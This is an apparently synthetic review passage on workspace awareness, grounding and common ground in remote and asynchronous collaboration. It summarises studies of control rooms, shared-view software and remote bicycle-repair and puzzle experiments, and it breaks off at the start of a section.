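# Workspace awareness and lost common ground in remote and asynchronous collaboration

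## What partners need to know about each other's work

People who work together follow what their partners are doing to the material they share, which researchers call workspace awareness. They also rely on things that both sides take for granted, which researchers call common ground. Both take almost no effort when people share a room. People who work apart or at different hours lose much of both, and psychologists and designers of group software have studied that loss since the 1980s and 1990s.

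Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a report in a shared file. One evening, the client tells Ana by phone that the board will read only the first two pages. That night she moves the recommendations to the front and cuts the history of the project to a paragraph. The next morning, Ben sees that most of the history is gone, assumes it was deleted by accident, and spends two hours restoring and polishing it.

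Ben knows only what he happens to notice of Ana's changes to the file, and he does not know what she now takes for granted about its readers. Software could solve the first problem completely without solving the second, since a perfect comparison of the two versions would list every moved paragraph but contain nothing about the board. Ana, in turn, may forget that Ben was not on the call, and then his restored history will look to her like carelessness or disagreement.

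### Common ground and grounding

In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) describes common ground as everything that a group of people believe they share, whether they know it, perceive it or merely assume it. This requires more than matching beliefs. In Clark's example, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, so each takes the expectation that they will meet to be a joint one. If each had only privately guessed that the other would turn up there, their expectations would match, but neither could count on the other.

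Some common ground is communal. For example, two dentists who have never met can each assume a lot about what the other knows. The rest is personal and comes from experiences people have shared. Ana and Ben have plenty of both kinds, but the phone call is common ground only between Ana and the client.

Partners add to their common ground through a back-and-forth called grounding. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) illustrate it with an excerpt from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. Barbara asks, "have a car?" Alan confirms, and Barbara answers no. Alan's question is a presentation, meaning he has put it forward but cannot yet treat it as understood. Barbara's query is evidence that something went wrong, which he repairs by confirming. Her "no" is evidence that she now understands, since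 it fits the question he meant to ask. Once he lets that answer stand, the question is part of their common ground.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs that they have been understood, rather than relying on a lack of complaints. These signs can be acknowledgments such as a nod or an "uh huh", a relevant reply, or unbroken attention. If acknowledgments were the only signs, grounding could never finish, because every "uh huh" would need another in return. A relevant reply moves the conversation on and needs no separate acknowledgment.

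How much evidence of understanding partners want depends on what they are doing. They aim for what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit right, repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. A speaker will often produce a rough phrase and let the listener help fix it, because that takes the pair less effort than a flawless sentence would take the speaker alone. This works only if the listener can answer at once.

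### What each medium offers

Whether a listener can do so depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have and apply them to seven media of their day. Shared files were not among the seven, so the last column below extends their analysis to the file that Ana and Ben edit at different hours.

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Video call | Email | Shared file |
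|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners are in the same physical surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
| Visibility | They can see each other | yes | yes | no | no |
| Audibility | They can hear each other speak | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cotemporality | One receives at about the moment the other produces | yes | yes | no | no |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | yes | yes | no | no |
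| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with nothing unrelated in between | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over what the sender produced | no | no | yes | the text only |
| Revisability | The sender can rework it in private first | no | no | yes | yes |

A video call lacks only one property on this list, copresence, but that is a bigger loss than it may appear. Partners on video may see each other but not what the other is doing or looking at, which is often what they need to see in shared work. Email has only two of the listed properties, and conversation has neither. The reader of an email has to work out what it is replying to and what the writer had in mind.

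The shared file scores almost the same as email and is in one respect worse. An email has an addressee. Ana's restructuring was a change to an object, and she sent Ben nothing. He can review the text she left, but not her reasons for leaving it that way. He may not even realise that there is something to interpret, which puts him in the lowest of the four states that Clark and Brennan distinguish in a listener, the state of not having noticed that anyone spoke. (With the file open on both screens at once, and a phone line between them, most of the column would change.)

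### Two meanings of mutual knowledge

Writers on this subject use "mutual knowledge" in two ways. In formal philosophy of knowledge, a fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it, whether or not they know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one student announces it, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

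In research on dispersed teams, mutual knowledge means knowledge that partners share and know they share. *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001), a study of thirteen such teams, uses the term this way, as does the rest of this report. Some philosophers use it for anything that everyone in a group knows, though philosophers of language often use the stronger sense too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference. Betty can email Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, or she can write to both at once. Both men learn the same fact either way, but only the joint message lets each of them rely on the other's knowing it.

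If each partner must know something, know that the other knows it, and so on without end, people who work by message cannot meet the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on common knowledge cites a formal result that a message can never become common knowledge in an asynchronous system, and illustrates the problem with a game devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Lizzi and Joanna want to dine wherever their favourite chef is cooking, at branch A or branch B of a restaurant. Meeting at the right branch is worth 2 to each, meeting at the wrong one is worth nothing, and anyone who turns up alone at B loses 4. The chef is slightly more likely to be at A, and only Lizzi learns where he is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna, Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message has a small chance ε of getting lost.

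If Joanna hears nothing, she goes to A, the safer and likelier place. Now suppose Lizzi has sent her message and received no confirmation. Either her message or Joanna's reply was lost. If each message has a chance ε of being lost, the chance that it was Lizzi's is 1/(2 − ε), a little over one half. Joanna is therefore more likely than not on her way to A, which makes B too risky for Lizzi. The same reasoning applies to each further confirmation. However many messages get through, two rational friends should both go to A, just as they would if they had sent no messages.

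Real friends would go to B after two or three emails, and Rubinstein remarked that the result offends intuition. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that both players are rational and have common knowledge of it, which makes the mathematics easier but is generally false of people. For shared work, the grounding criterion looks like the better standard. Ben needed only one sentence about the board, not endless levels of knowledge, and Ana needed only some sign that he had read it.

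### Knowing what a partner is doing

That sentence would have dealt with Ana's assumptions, whereas workspace awareness concerns her actions. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) defines workspace awareness as the up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction with a shared workspace. It includes where the partner is working, what they are doing and what they will do next.

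The definition of workspace awareness excludes knowing who is around and free to talk. A green dot beside Ana's name shows Ben that he could call her, but not which chapter she is reworking. The definition also excludes knowing the state of the file, because the concept is about people and how they act on the work.

At a table, people get this information without trying, from a partner's visible movements (consequential communication) and from the objects as they change (feedthrough). Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons why software loses it. Screens and mice carry only a fraction of what people perceive across a table. Actions on a computer also produce less to perceive, since a keystroke can replace a reach across the desk. And many programs don't display even the information they have. Gutwin and Greenberg's example is a shared electronic whiteboard on which two people have scrolled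 to different regions. Each person's drawing reaches the other's machine, but neither can tell where the other is working without asking.

Workspace awareness derives from situation awareness, a concept that came out of research on military pilots. A pilot has more information than anyone can absorb. Two people sorting photographic slides on a table don't have that problem, but if they do the task through software that doesn't show what they would ordinarily see, they have too little information. Designers therefore mostly need to supply what is missing, at least at the start.

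Gutwin and Greenberg built their framework for two to five people working at the same time on a medium-sized surface. It does not cover Ben's situation at eight in the morning, hours after Ana stopped working on the file. He has no live activity to follow, and he lacks change awareness, the ability to track what others changed while he was away.

### Why different hours are harder than different places

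When partners work different hours, grounding also slows down or stops. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, follows an emailed lunch invitation from Don to Michael. Don cannot be sure that Michael's computer is on, that Michael has noticed the message, that he knows "Arizona" is a restaurant, or that he is free. Michael replies to the message instead of going straight out to find a cab, and the lunch becomes common ground only after enough evidence has gone back and forth. The same exchange is much quicker by telephone. Clark and Brennan add that when messages do not arrive as they are produced, a correction started by the other person takes a great deal of effort, so writers try to guess which misunderstandings might arise and prevent them.

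People are bad at guessing what a partner needs to be told, at least when they speak without preparation. In Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004), Stanford students acting as "directors" described ten small Lego models for "builders" to assemble. Fourteen pairs talked across a table with a barrier that hid the builder's blocks from the director. Ten other directors recorded their instructions on tape, and their builders worked from the tapes later, pausing and rewinding as they liked. The pairs who could talk got 5% of the models wrong, while the builders with tapes got 39% wrong. The best of the taped pairs did no better than the worst of the talking ones. Clark and Krych then gave a new builder the worst set of tapes, from which the original builder had failed on all ten models, and he failed on nine. The instructions, which no builder could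 question as they were being recorded, seem to have been mainly at fault.

In the experiment, hiding faces made no measurable difference to the pairs who could talk, which gives little support to the idea that the missing feedback is mainly facial. In those pairs, a question or a hesitation could reveal a misunderstanding while the director was still there to deal with it. When partners work at different hours, neither is there to notice the other's confusion as it arises.

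The 39% probably overstates the difficulty for someone who writes a careful handover note, though Ana left none. The directors were speaking spontaneously, and Clark and Krych point out that professional writers learn to manage without immediate feedback.

Ana may not have thought one necessary. In the experiments in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), participants said ambiguous sentences with a particular meaning in mind, then estimated whether the addressee had understood. They overestimated how often they had been understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not show the same consistent bias, so knowing the meaning cannot fully explain the speakers' overestimation. In conversation, a speaker soon learns of a misunderstanding from a wrong reply, but Ana finds out only when she wakes up and opens the file.

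The partner can also be a computer. Brennan describes Don trying to copy two files into a public directory on an older computer system. He types a command for each, and each time the system returns only a prompt. The directory did not exist, so the system had written both files to a single file named "public", and the second had overwritten the first. Users of these systems learned to list a directory's contents after every copy, a habit that Brennan treats as grounding with an uncooperative partner.

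An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a browser, often while the person who set the task is away. When that person returns, as Ben did, the work has already changed. In Clark's view, people can establish only limited personal common ground with such a partner.

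## Control rooms and shared tables: how people keep track in one room

To restore workspace awareness to people who work apart, researchers first had to learn how people in one room maintain it. Control rooms were good places to study this because their staff depend on one another from minute to minute and have little time to explain themselves. In *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff (1991) used video and sound recordings, observation and interviews to study the staff who ran the Bakerloo Line of the London Underground.

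### A control room on the London Underground

The line controller managed the gaps between trains and tried to keep the trains to a paper timetable. At the same desk, an information assistant made announcements to passengers. Both could see a display of the trains' positions and camera pictures of the platforms.

The two workers had separate formal duties, but each needed to know what the other was doing. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a site for digests of academic papers, they listened to each other's telephone calls while doing their own work. The assistant could infer from one side of a conversation what had gone wrong on the line and start making the necessary calls. Heath and Luff called this monitoring "surreptitious" because the two gave each other plenty of space and often did not interact directly.

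The controller also made the work easier for the assistant to follow. While revising the timetable after a disruption, the controller muttered numbers, which let the assistant hear what was changing and prepare for it. The controller could also word a phone call to a driver so that the assistant, sitting within earshot, learned something too.

Heath, Luff and their colleagues later found the same habit of muttering aloud among dealers in a financial trading room. Gutwin and Greenberg quote the researchers' suggestion that such "outlouds" are less obtrusive than informing a particular person. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding suggests why. A remark addressed to someone calls for a sign that they have understood it, whereas a colleague can take in a mutter, or ignore it, without stopping work. The controller gets no acknowledgement, but can often tell from what the assistant does next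 whether the assistant took it in.

The controller and assistant also caught each other's oversights indirectly. Once, when the controller was on the phone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line, the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor, trying to attract the controller's attention without interrupting. Announcing the problem would have meant telling the controller how to do a job that was formally the controller's.

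The displays gave both of them the same facts about the trains, but Heath and Luff argued that making sense of such cues also required knowing what they called the "natural history of the day", the crises and timetable changes the pair had been through since the shift began. A glance at one stretch of line means more to someone who knows the stretch has been causing trouble all morning. That history was part of the pair's common ground, and they built it up largely by overhearing and watching each other.

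Heath and Luff warned against giving everyone in the room a separate display, because the controller would no longer be able to see what the assistant was glancing at. They preferred an electronic timetable that staff would mark with a pen, much as they marked the paper one, and that would immediately show each change to everyone who used it.

### What people keep track of

Underground controllers do specialized work, and someone designing a shared whiteboard cannot copy their control room. Gutwin and Greenberg built a more general account from earlier studies and their own observations. They watched pairs do puzzles and lay out newspaper pages at a table, then spent about six hours in a student newsroom and four with air traffic controllers in Calgary. They describe these observations as informal, and a researcher took part in some of them. The resulting framework classifies what people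 do and contains few claims that an experiment could disprove.

Its first part lists what a person may know about a partner's current activity.

| Category | Element | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Presence | Is anyone else here? |
| Who | Identity | Who is it? |
| Who | Authorship | Who is making that change? |
| What | Action | What are they doing? |
| What | Intention | What is the action for? |
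| What | Artifact | Which object are they working on? |
| Where | Location | Where are they working? |
| Where | Gaze | Where are they looking? |
| Where | View | How much can they see? |
| Where | Reach | Where can they change things? |

A separate list covers the past, which matters most to someone who has been away. At a table, people generally know all ten of the elements above without thinking about them, and the last four hardly seem worth distinguishing. On a screen, those four can differ. Someone may have one corner of a large drawing in view, be looking at a single line in it, and still be able to move objects elsewhere using a small map of the whole drawing.

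Designers don't need to display everything on the list. If each person always works in a fixed area, for instance, the software doesn't need to show where the others are. How much detail to show depends on how closely people are working together, and how often to update it depends on how fast the information changes.

### Bodies, objects and talk

People gather this information from other people's bodies, the objects they work on, and their speech and deliberate gestures. Gutwin and Greenberg name a mechanism for each source.

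In consequential communication, people learn what someone is doing by seeing them do it, even though that person doesn't set out to inform anyone. Gutwin and Greenberg take an example from the psychologist Donald Norman. When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever, the first officer can see the movement without paying conscious attention, so both pilots know that the wheels have been lowered. In a study of piloting teams by Leon Segal, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. Segal took this to mean that they were watching what their partner did with the display as well as reading it.

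Feedthrough comes from the objects. When someone cuts paper, the cutter can hear from the scissors that the blades are working, and everyone nearby can hear that someone is cutting. Feedthrough can work even when the person is out of sight. In Calgary, the departures controller could not follow everything the arrivals controller did, but could infer what the colleague had been doing when an aircraft's status on the screen changed from "approaching" to "landed".

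Intentional communication includes speech and gesture. People sometimes state what they are doing, though in Gutwin and Greenberg's table tasks they did so mainly when a partner asked or when the pair were dividing up the work. People also overhear each other. Navigation teams on navy ships talk over an open circuit, so experienced members can monitor a junior one and juniors can learn by listening. People also talk to themselves as they work. The pairs laying out newspaper pages said things like "I'm going to cut this article". The Underground controllers were less direct, and a curse or a phrase from a song could be enough to inform their colleagues.

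### What awareness makes possible

Gutwin and Greenberg list five activities that depend on this information: managing coupling, simplifying communication, coordinating actions, anticipating others and helping them.

Coupling is how closely people are working together at a given moment, measured by how much work one person can do before needing to talk to someone else or get something from them. Two people who are each writing a chapter are loosely coupled, and become tightly coupled when they argue over a sentence in the introduction. Most shared work moves back and forth between loose and tight coupling, and people need to know when a partner is ready to switch. The dealers whom Heath, Luff and their colleagues studied waited to speak until a coworker had finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. Someone who cannot see what a colleague is doing will interrupt at worse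 moments and miss chances to work together.

Awareness also lets people say less. If two people building a model tower both know which piece one of them is holding and where it might go, one can ask "do you think it will fit?" without describing the piece, the tower and the gap at the top. This works only if the speaker knows what the listener can see, so Gutwin and Greenberg count workspace awareness as part of the partners' common ground.

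People around a drawing constantly coordinate small movements, such as keeping their hands out of each other's way, without discussing it. The Calgary controllers anticipated handovers. Regional controllers hand over each flight when it comes within 35 miles of the city by tagging its icon on the screen, and a Calgary controller accepts it by pressing a key with the cursor over the icon. Calgary controllers often put the cursor there as soon as the aircraft appeared at the edge of the screen, before it was tagged. To help a partner, people need to know what the partner still lacks. In one puzzle, a participant noticed that her partner was short of a triangular piece, found one and put it in place for her.

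### How early shared software lost it

Gutwin and Greenberg attribute software's loss of this information to poor devices, less visible actions and programs that fail to pass on the information they have. These problems are easy to recognise in the shared drawing programs of the 1980s and early 1990s, which showed a partner's hands and body as a moving pointer, if at all. *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware* (Greenberg and Gutwin, 1998) describes one program, XSketch, that sent nothing to the other person until a stroke was finished, apparently to save network traffic. Another, We-Met, transmitted the drawing as it was being made but gave people no way to point at it.

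In John Tang's study of eight short design sessions around large sheets of paper, storing information accounted for only about a quarter of what people did. The rest was expressing ideas and managing the interaction, for example by taking turns. Gestures made up about 35% of all actions. This suggests that XSketch's design, which made sense if a shared drawing was just a place to store marks, left out much of what people do when they draw together. Partners would still end up with identical drawings, but neither would see the other hesitate over a line or point at one.

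Greenberg and Gutwin's early program GroupSketch sent every movement and showed everyone's pointer, but it held all users to the same view. That suited only intense joint work, since nobody could draw elsewhere on their own. Letting people scroll separately fixed this but brought back the older problem that people who had scrolled away could no longer see what the others were doing.

### Testing a map that shows the other person

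One remedy was the radar view, a miniature of the whole workspace with a rectangle for each person marking the part they can currently see. Gutwin and Greenberg tested it in an experiment and reported the results in *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability* (1998) and, more fully, in *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support* (1998), which became a journal article in 1999.

Forty people worked in pairs, using a program to assemble pipelines. The workspace was four times the size of the screen in each direction, so partners could easily lose track of each other. Every pair had a miniature of the workspace in the corner of the screen. For half the pairs, this was an overview that marked only the user's own position and updated an object's position only after someone had finished moving it. The other half had a radar view, which also showed a rectangle marking the partner's position,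 both partners' pointers, and objects as they moved.

Each pair did three tasks. In Follow, one partner had a paper map of ten joints to weld and had to guide the other, who had the welding tool but no map, to each joint. In Copy, one partner had a picture of a structure and had to show the other, at the opposite end of the workspace, which pieces to take and where to put them. In Direct, one partner had a map and talked the other through adding six pieces to a network, but could see what was happening only through the miniature. Gutwin and Greenberg timed the tasks and counted the words people used to give directions or identify pieces.

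| Task | Minutes with radar | Minutes with overview | Words with radar | Words with overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.21 | 4.58 | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.36 | 3.12 | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.19 | 4.39 | 224 | 281 |

The radar pairs took 30% less time than the overview pairs in Follow and 27% less in Direct, and they used fewer than half as many words in Follow. Only these three of the six differences in the table were statistically significant. The type of miniature accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in pairs' times in Follow and a third in Direct.

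The recordings help explain the gains. In Follow, without the radar, the partner with the overview had to describe each joint in words, which was hard because the pipes looked so alike. With the radar, the welder could line up one rectangle with the other to reach the right place. The partner with the map still talked, but said things like "now, way over here" and relied on the radar for the details.

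In Direct, the radar helped because evidence of the partner's movements arrived sooner. With the overview, the person giving directions learned where the partner had gone only when the partner said so or dropped a piece of pipe. By then the partner might be in the wrong corner, and one exasperated director said, "I can't see where you are." With the radar, the director saw a wrong turn as it began and could say "up, up, up" until the partner was in the right place. The pair still had to do what Clark and Brennan call grounding, but the evidence of understanding now arrived during the instruction instead of after it. Running corrections like these are easier to plan and harder to misunderstand than descriptions, but they use about as many words, which may be why the word count hardly fell.

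The Copy task showed no benefit from the radar view. Pairs who had it were a little slower and wordier, and on average rated the task as harder, though none of these differences was significant. Part of the reason is that the overview already gave partners most of the information they needed. A leader could drag a piece out of the stockpile and drop it, and the partner would see which one had moved. The radar added only the sight of the piece while it was moving. More surprisingly, more of the radar pairs seem to have described pieces in words, which was slower than showing them. One leader noticed she was doing this and said, "I keep forgetting that we can both see the same radar view." She and her partner both had the information on their screens, but for a while she did not treat it as shared.

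After the first three tasks, pairs switched to the other miniature and repeated the tasks. Those who lost the radar became about 40 seconds slower at Follow and nearly half a minute slower at Direct, even though practice should have made them faster. All 38 participants who gave a preference chose the radar. Questionnaires filled in after the first round had shown no significant difference in effort. Gutwin and Greenberg suspect that people could not judge the effort properly until they had something to compare it with.

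The tasks favored the radar. In Follow and Direct, one partner's only job was to convey locations, and the director in Direct had no view of the work other than the radar. Gutwin and Greenberg acknowledge that they had to constrain the tasks carefully to detect any difference, and they expect a smaller effect in ordinary work, only some of which depends on knowing where a partner is. The pairs also worked in the same room rather than remotely, at angled desks where they could see each other and talk freely but could not see each other's screens. The experiment supports only the conclusion that showing a partner's position and movements helps when people need that information and would struggle to put it into words.

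### Does "awareness" explain anything?

Gutwin and Greenberg's framework appeared in a 2002 special issue of the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, Kjeld Schmidt's introduction to the issue, Schmidt complained that researchers used "awareness" for everything from knowledge of a subject, as in "cancer awareness", to the exchange of instant messages, and often failed to say what people were supposed to be aware of. He thought the important question was how people's ways of displaying and monitoring their work become so subtly attuned to each other.

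The objection is that "awareness" names a result, not a mechanism. Saying that the Underground staff worked together smoothly because they were aware of each other restates what an observer has already seen without explaining how they did it. A designer who sets out to "support awareness" still doesn't know what to build.

Gutwin and Greenberg usefully restrict the term "awareness" to people's interaction with a shared workspace and break it down into elements that a designer can check one by one. When they checked an early radar view that showed only objects moving, they found that it lacked information about location, activity and identity, so they added rectangles, pointers and then photographs.

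Gutwin and Greenberg also partly explain how people keep track. Consequential communication, feedthrough and intentional communication are mechanisms of a sort, and they place these in a cycle taken from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. What people already know guides where they look, what they find changes what they know, and the new knowledge guides where they look next. This fits the Calgary controller who knows that a handover is due and waits with the cursor over the aircraft.

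But the cycle describes only the person watching, and Schmidt was asking about the person being watched as well. In the framework's account of consequential communication, one person acts without meaning to inform anyone, and another picks up information from the action. The information assistant's glances do not fit this account, because they were meant for the controller. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Sanchez Svensson, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2002), published in the same special issue, examines how people design actions like these so that others will unobtrusively notice something they might otherwise have missed.

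The framework partly covers such cases, because it includes deliberate actions that replace words, as when a shopper puts groceries on the counter to show that she wants to buy them. An action like that has to be conspicuous enough for the clerk to recognise it as a request. The glances had to be conspicuous too, but they also had to pass for ordinary glances, or they would have become the open correction that the assistant was avoiding. In the pipeline experiment, some people with the plain overview also made themselves visible on purpose, though without the tact. They moved a section of pipe back and forth because they knew that each move would show up on their partner's screen.

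Designers may be able to manage without a full theory of how people do this. Gutwin and Greenberg favour displays that show actions in the place and form in which they occur, so that people can apply the skills they already have. The Follow task is encouraging, since pairs with the radar came to rely on the rectangles without being told to. But it is hard to know which details to keep. The radar view shows where a partner's pointer is and what part of the workspace they can see, but not where they are looking, and in the control room the assistant conveyed the whole message through eye movements. Schmidt and Randall (2016), in *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'*, found that researchers were still nowhere near agreement on what awareness is.

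## Bicycle repair and puzzles: what seeing the same thing adds

The pipeline experiment showed that a view of a partner's movements can save time, but a view can help in more than one way. A teacher looking over a student's shoulder may see that the student has finished one stage of a problem and is ready to hear about the next. She may also see, from the same page, that the student has misunderstood what she just said. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, use this example to separate following the state of a task, which they call situation awareness, from checking that an instruction was understood, which is part of grounding. Most earlier experiments, they point out, could not tell the two apart. (Unlike workspace awareness, situation awareness in this sense includes the state of the objects.)

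The three of them and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran two sets of experiments on what a shared view adds. In one, a helper advises someone repairing a bicycle. In the other, the task is a puzzle on a screen, which lets the experimenters control exactly what the helper sees.

### Repairing a bicycle with a remote helper

*Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) reports two bicycle repair experiments. In the first, 60 students attempted three repairs, alone or with remote advice from one of two repair experts. Each student wore a headset with a small camera above the left eye and a tiny screen in front of the right eye, which displayed a repair manual. Some pairs could only talk, while others also had video that showed the expert roughly what the student was facing.

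Workers who had an expert's help took 7.5 minutes on average to complete a repair, while those working alone took 16.5. The assisted workers also earned 79% of the available points for quality, compared with 51% for the others. Adding video to the voice link improved neither speed nor quality.

Video did change how the pairs talked. Workers whose expert could not see them said more about which tool they were holding, what they had just finished and whether they had understood. Experts who could see the work offered more help without being asked and more often clarified what they had already said.

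When a worker described the state of the repair, the expert responded with help more often with video (56% of the time) than without it (42%). An expert who can already see the bicycle doesn't need the description, and so may take it as a hint that the worker is stuck. Experts responded to explicit questions with help more than 90% of the time, with or without video. Observers classified these remarks during the sessions and agreed with each other only moderately, so the smaller differences are not very reliable. The finding about unprompted help comes from transcripts of a single step in one repair.

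The first experiment had no pairs working side by side, so it could not measure how much of the benefit of being together the video provided. The second had 25 workers and 12 helpers, three of them experts and nine novices with a little training. Every worker did one repair beside the helper, one over video and one by voice alone.

| | Side by side | Video and voice | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|
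| Minutes per repair | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Utterances per repair | 80 | 138 | 123 |

Pairs with video again finished no faster than pairs with voice alone. They produced slightly more utterances, but the difference was not significant. Surprisingly, pairs with expert helpers were not significantly faster than pairs with novice helpers.

### Why the video fell short

Kraut and colleagues thought it unlikely that helpers needed to see the worker's face, since many earlier studies had found no benefit from video of people's heads. Hiding faces had also made no measurable difference to Clark and Krych's Lego builders.

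A more plausible reason is that the helper saw only part of the work. The camera moved with the worker's head, so parts on the table or the far side of the bicycle were often out of view, and small parts were hard to make out. When one worker said that tightening was the hardest part, the helper beside them replied, "You're loosening it right now." Another helper, working over video, had to ask whether the worker was loosening or tightening and couldn't check the answer.

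Partners using video also had to find out what they had in common. Workers asked questions such as "Can you see the table?", and helpers reported that they couldn't quite see some part. Talk about what people saw, knew or understood made up a larger share of the conversation over video than over a voice link, where people know they share no view, or in person, where they can see what the other is looking at. Over video, one worker held up a part and said, "Look at this," and the helper answered, "Look at what?" Although the picture was on both screens, the pair could not rely on it as common ground until they had agreed on what it showed.

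Remote helpers also could not point, which made it harder to identify parts such as the derailleur, the mechanism that moves the chain from one ring to another. A helper beside the worker could point to it and call it "this thing". Over video, a worker could hold it in front of the camera and say "That?" A helper on the voice link had to describe two bolts and a clamp shaped like a stretched letter "c".

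Workers on video used words such as "this" and "those" for parts of the bicycle, but helpers on video did not. The worker's screen showed the helper's face and upper body, so the worker could see the helper's hand move. But the hand on the screen had no spatial relation to the bicycle, so the worker couldn't tell which part the helper was pointing at. "If I could point to it, it's right there," one frustrated helper said.

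Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, mention transmission problems with the video equipment and a camera that slipped on the worker's head. The equipment was also early, since Kraut, Miller and Siegel had published results from the first bicycle experiment in 1996, in *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks*. The comparison with voice alone is therefore more a test of one awkward video system than of video in general.

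A later experiment by Fussell, Setlock and Kraut, in which instructors guided people building a robot, had a different result. Pairs did better with video of the workspace than with voice alone, and a fixed camera with a wide view worked better than one on the worker's head. Gergle and colleagues noted in 2004 that, also unlike in the bicycle study, partners could make gestures that were visible in the video. This fits the complaint about pointing, but the task and the cameras also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the gestures contributed.

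A remote person can point without showing a hand. The engineer Hideaki Kuzuoka and colleagues built systems that let the person do this with a laser, which puts a spot of light on the object itself. Kraut and colleagues recommend some means of gesturing within the shared view, along with a wide picture and a clear indication of what each person can see. They also suggest that software could sometimes replace the picture with a message, such as a notice that the worker has picked up the wrench.

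### A puzzle in place of the bicycle

With a real bicycle, the experimenters could not vary the helper's view one feature at a time. In the puzzle experiments, a worker chooses four blocks from a set of eight and arranges them on a screen to match a target pattern that only the helper can see. The helper cannot move the blocks, but the two can talk freely. The helper's screen shows the worker's arrangement immediately, three seconds late or not at all.

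In the 2004 experiment, 12 pairs of students each solved 24 puzzles. Half the pairs had blocks of fixed colours. The other half had blocks whose colours drifted, changing noticeably about every five seconds, so a description like "the red one" soon stopped working. The 2013 paper includes a similar experiment, also with 12 pairs, in which the blocks were either plain or covered in tartan patterns that have no everyday names.

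| Helper's view of the arrangement | Seconds per puzzle, 2004 | Seconds per puzzle, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Three seconds late | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| None | 76.7 | 74.6 |

An immediate view cut the time pairs took to finish the puzzle by about a third in both experiments. A picture three seconds late was not significantly better than no picture. The view mattered most when the blocks were hard to name. Without it, pairs took much longer with tartan blocks than with plain-coloured ones, but with an immediate view the difference almost disappeared.

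In the 2004 paper, puzzles with overlapping blocks took longer than those whose blocks only touched, but a shared view did not help significantly more with the overlapping ones. These results don't quite support the abstract's further claim that a shared view is more useful when a task is visually complex.

### A move in place of a reply

Two excerpts from the tartan puzzles show how pairs spend their time. In one, the helper can see the arrangement and describes a block with grey lines on top and brown lines on the left. The worker, who never speaks in the excerpt, moves the right block into view. The helper immediately says where to put it, watches it arrive, says "yeah perfect", asks for a slight adjustment and starts describing the next block.

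In the other excerpt, the helper has no view and describes a block with blue stripes. The worker breaks in to ask whether there is just one stripe up the middle, finds the block, moves it and says, "I got it." This could mean that the worker has understood or has picked up the block, and the helper carries on describing it. The helper explains where the block goes only after the worker says, "yeah, I got it." The worker also has to say "ok, done" when the block is in place.

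Under Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, moving the right block is evidence that the worker has understood. It is better evidence than "I got it", because people can believe they have understood an instruction when they haven't. The movement also shows the helper that it is time for the next step.

The worker's silence depends on knowing that the helper is watching. The workers' own screen was the same in every condition, but their talk changed more than the helpers' did, and the experimenters had told each pair beforehand what the helper would be able to see. With time held constant, pairs with no shared view used about 2.3 times as many words as pairs with an immediate one, and workers accounted for most of the increase. Workers with no shared view also said much more often that they had understood. A worker who could rely on being seen could move the block instead of replying. The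 movement was therefore ordinary work that also served as a message, like the glances of the information assistant on the Underground, rather than purely consequential communication.

### How late the picture can arrive

Because three seconds is a long delay for a video link, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell ran a further study in 2006 that varied the delay from 60 to 3,300 milliseconds. They report in the 2013 paper that communication broke down once the picture was more than 950 milliseconds late.

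In the three-second condition, the voices still arrived without delay, so the picture lagged behind the conversation. A helper who says "left a bit" and sees nothing move can't tell whether the worker misunderstood or has already moved the block. By the time a mistake appears on the screen, the worker may have corrected it or built on it.

Workers only partly allowed for the delay. In the 2004 experiment, they announced completed moves more often when the picture was late. But pairs confirmed their understanding of instructions only slightly more often than with an immediate view, and less than half as often as with no view. They seem to have kept relying on the late picture even though it saved them little time.

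The 950-millisecond figure comes from people moving blocks around a screen, and the tolerable delay may be longer or shorter in other work. Gergle and colleagues expected delay to do more harm in an operating room, where things change quickly, than in a discussion of an architect's plans.

### Telling the two functions apart

A delayed picture makes it harder both to follow the task and to check understanding, so the delay experiments could not show which of these mattered. The 2013 paper reports two more experiments, each designed to disrupt one of these functions and leave the other mostly intact.

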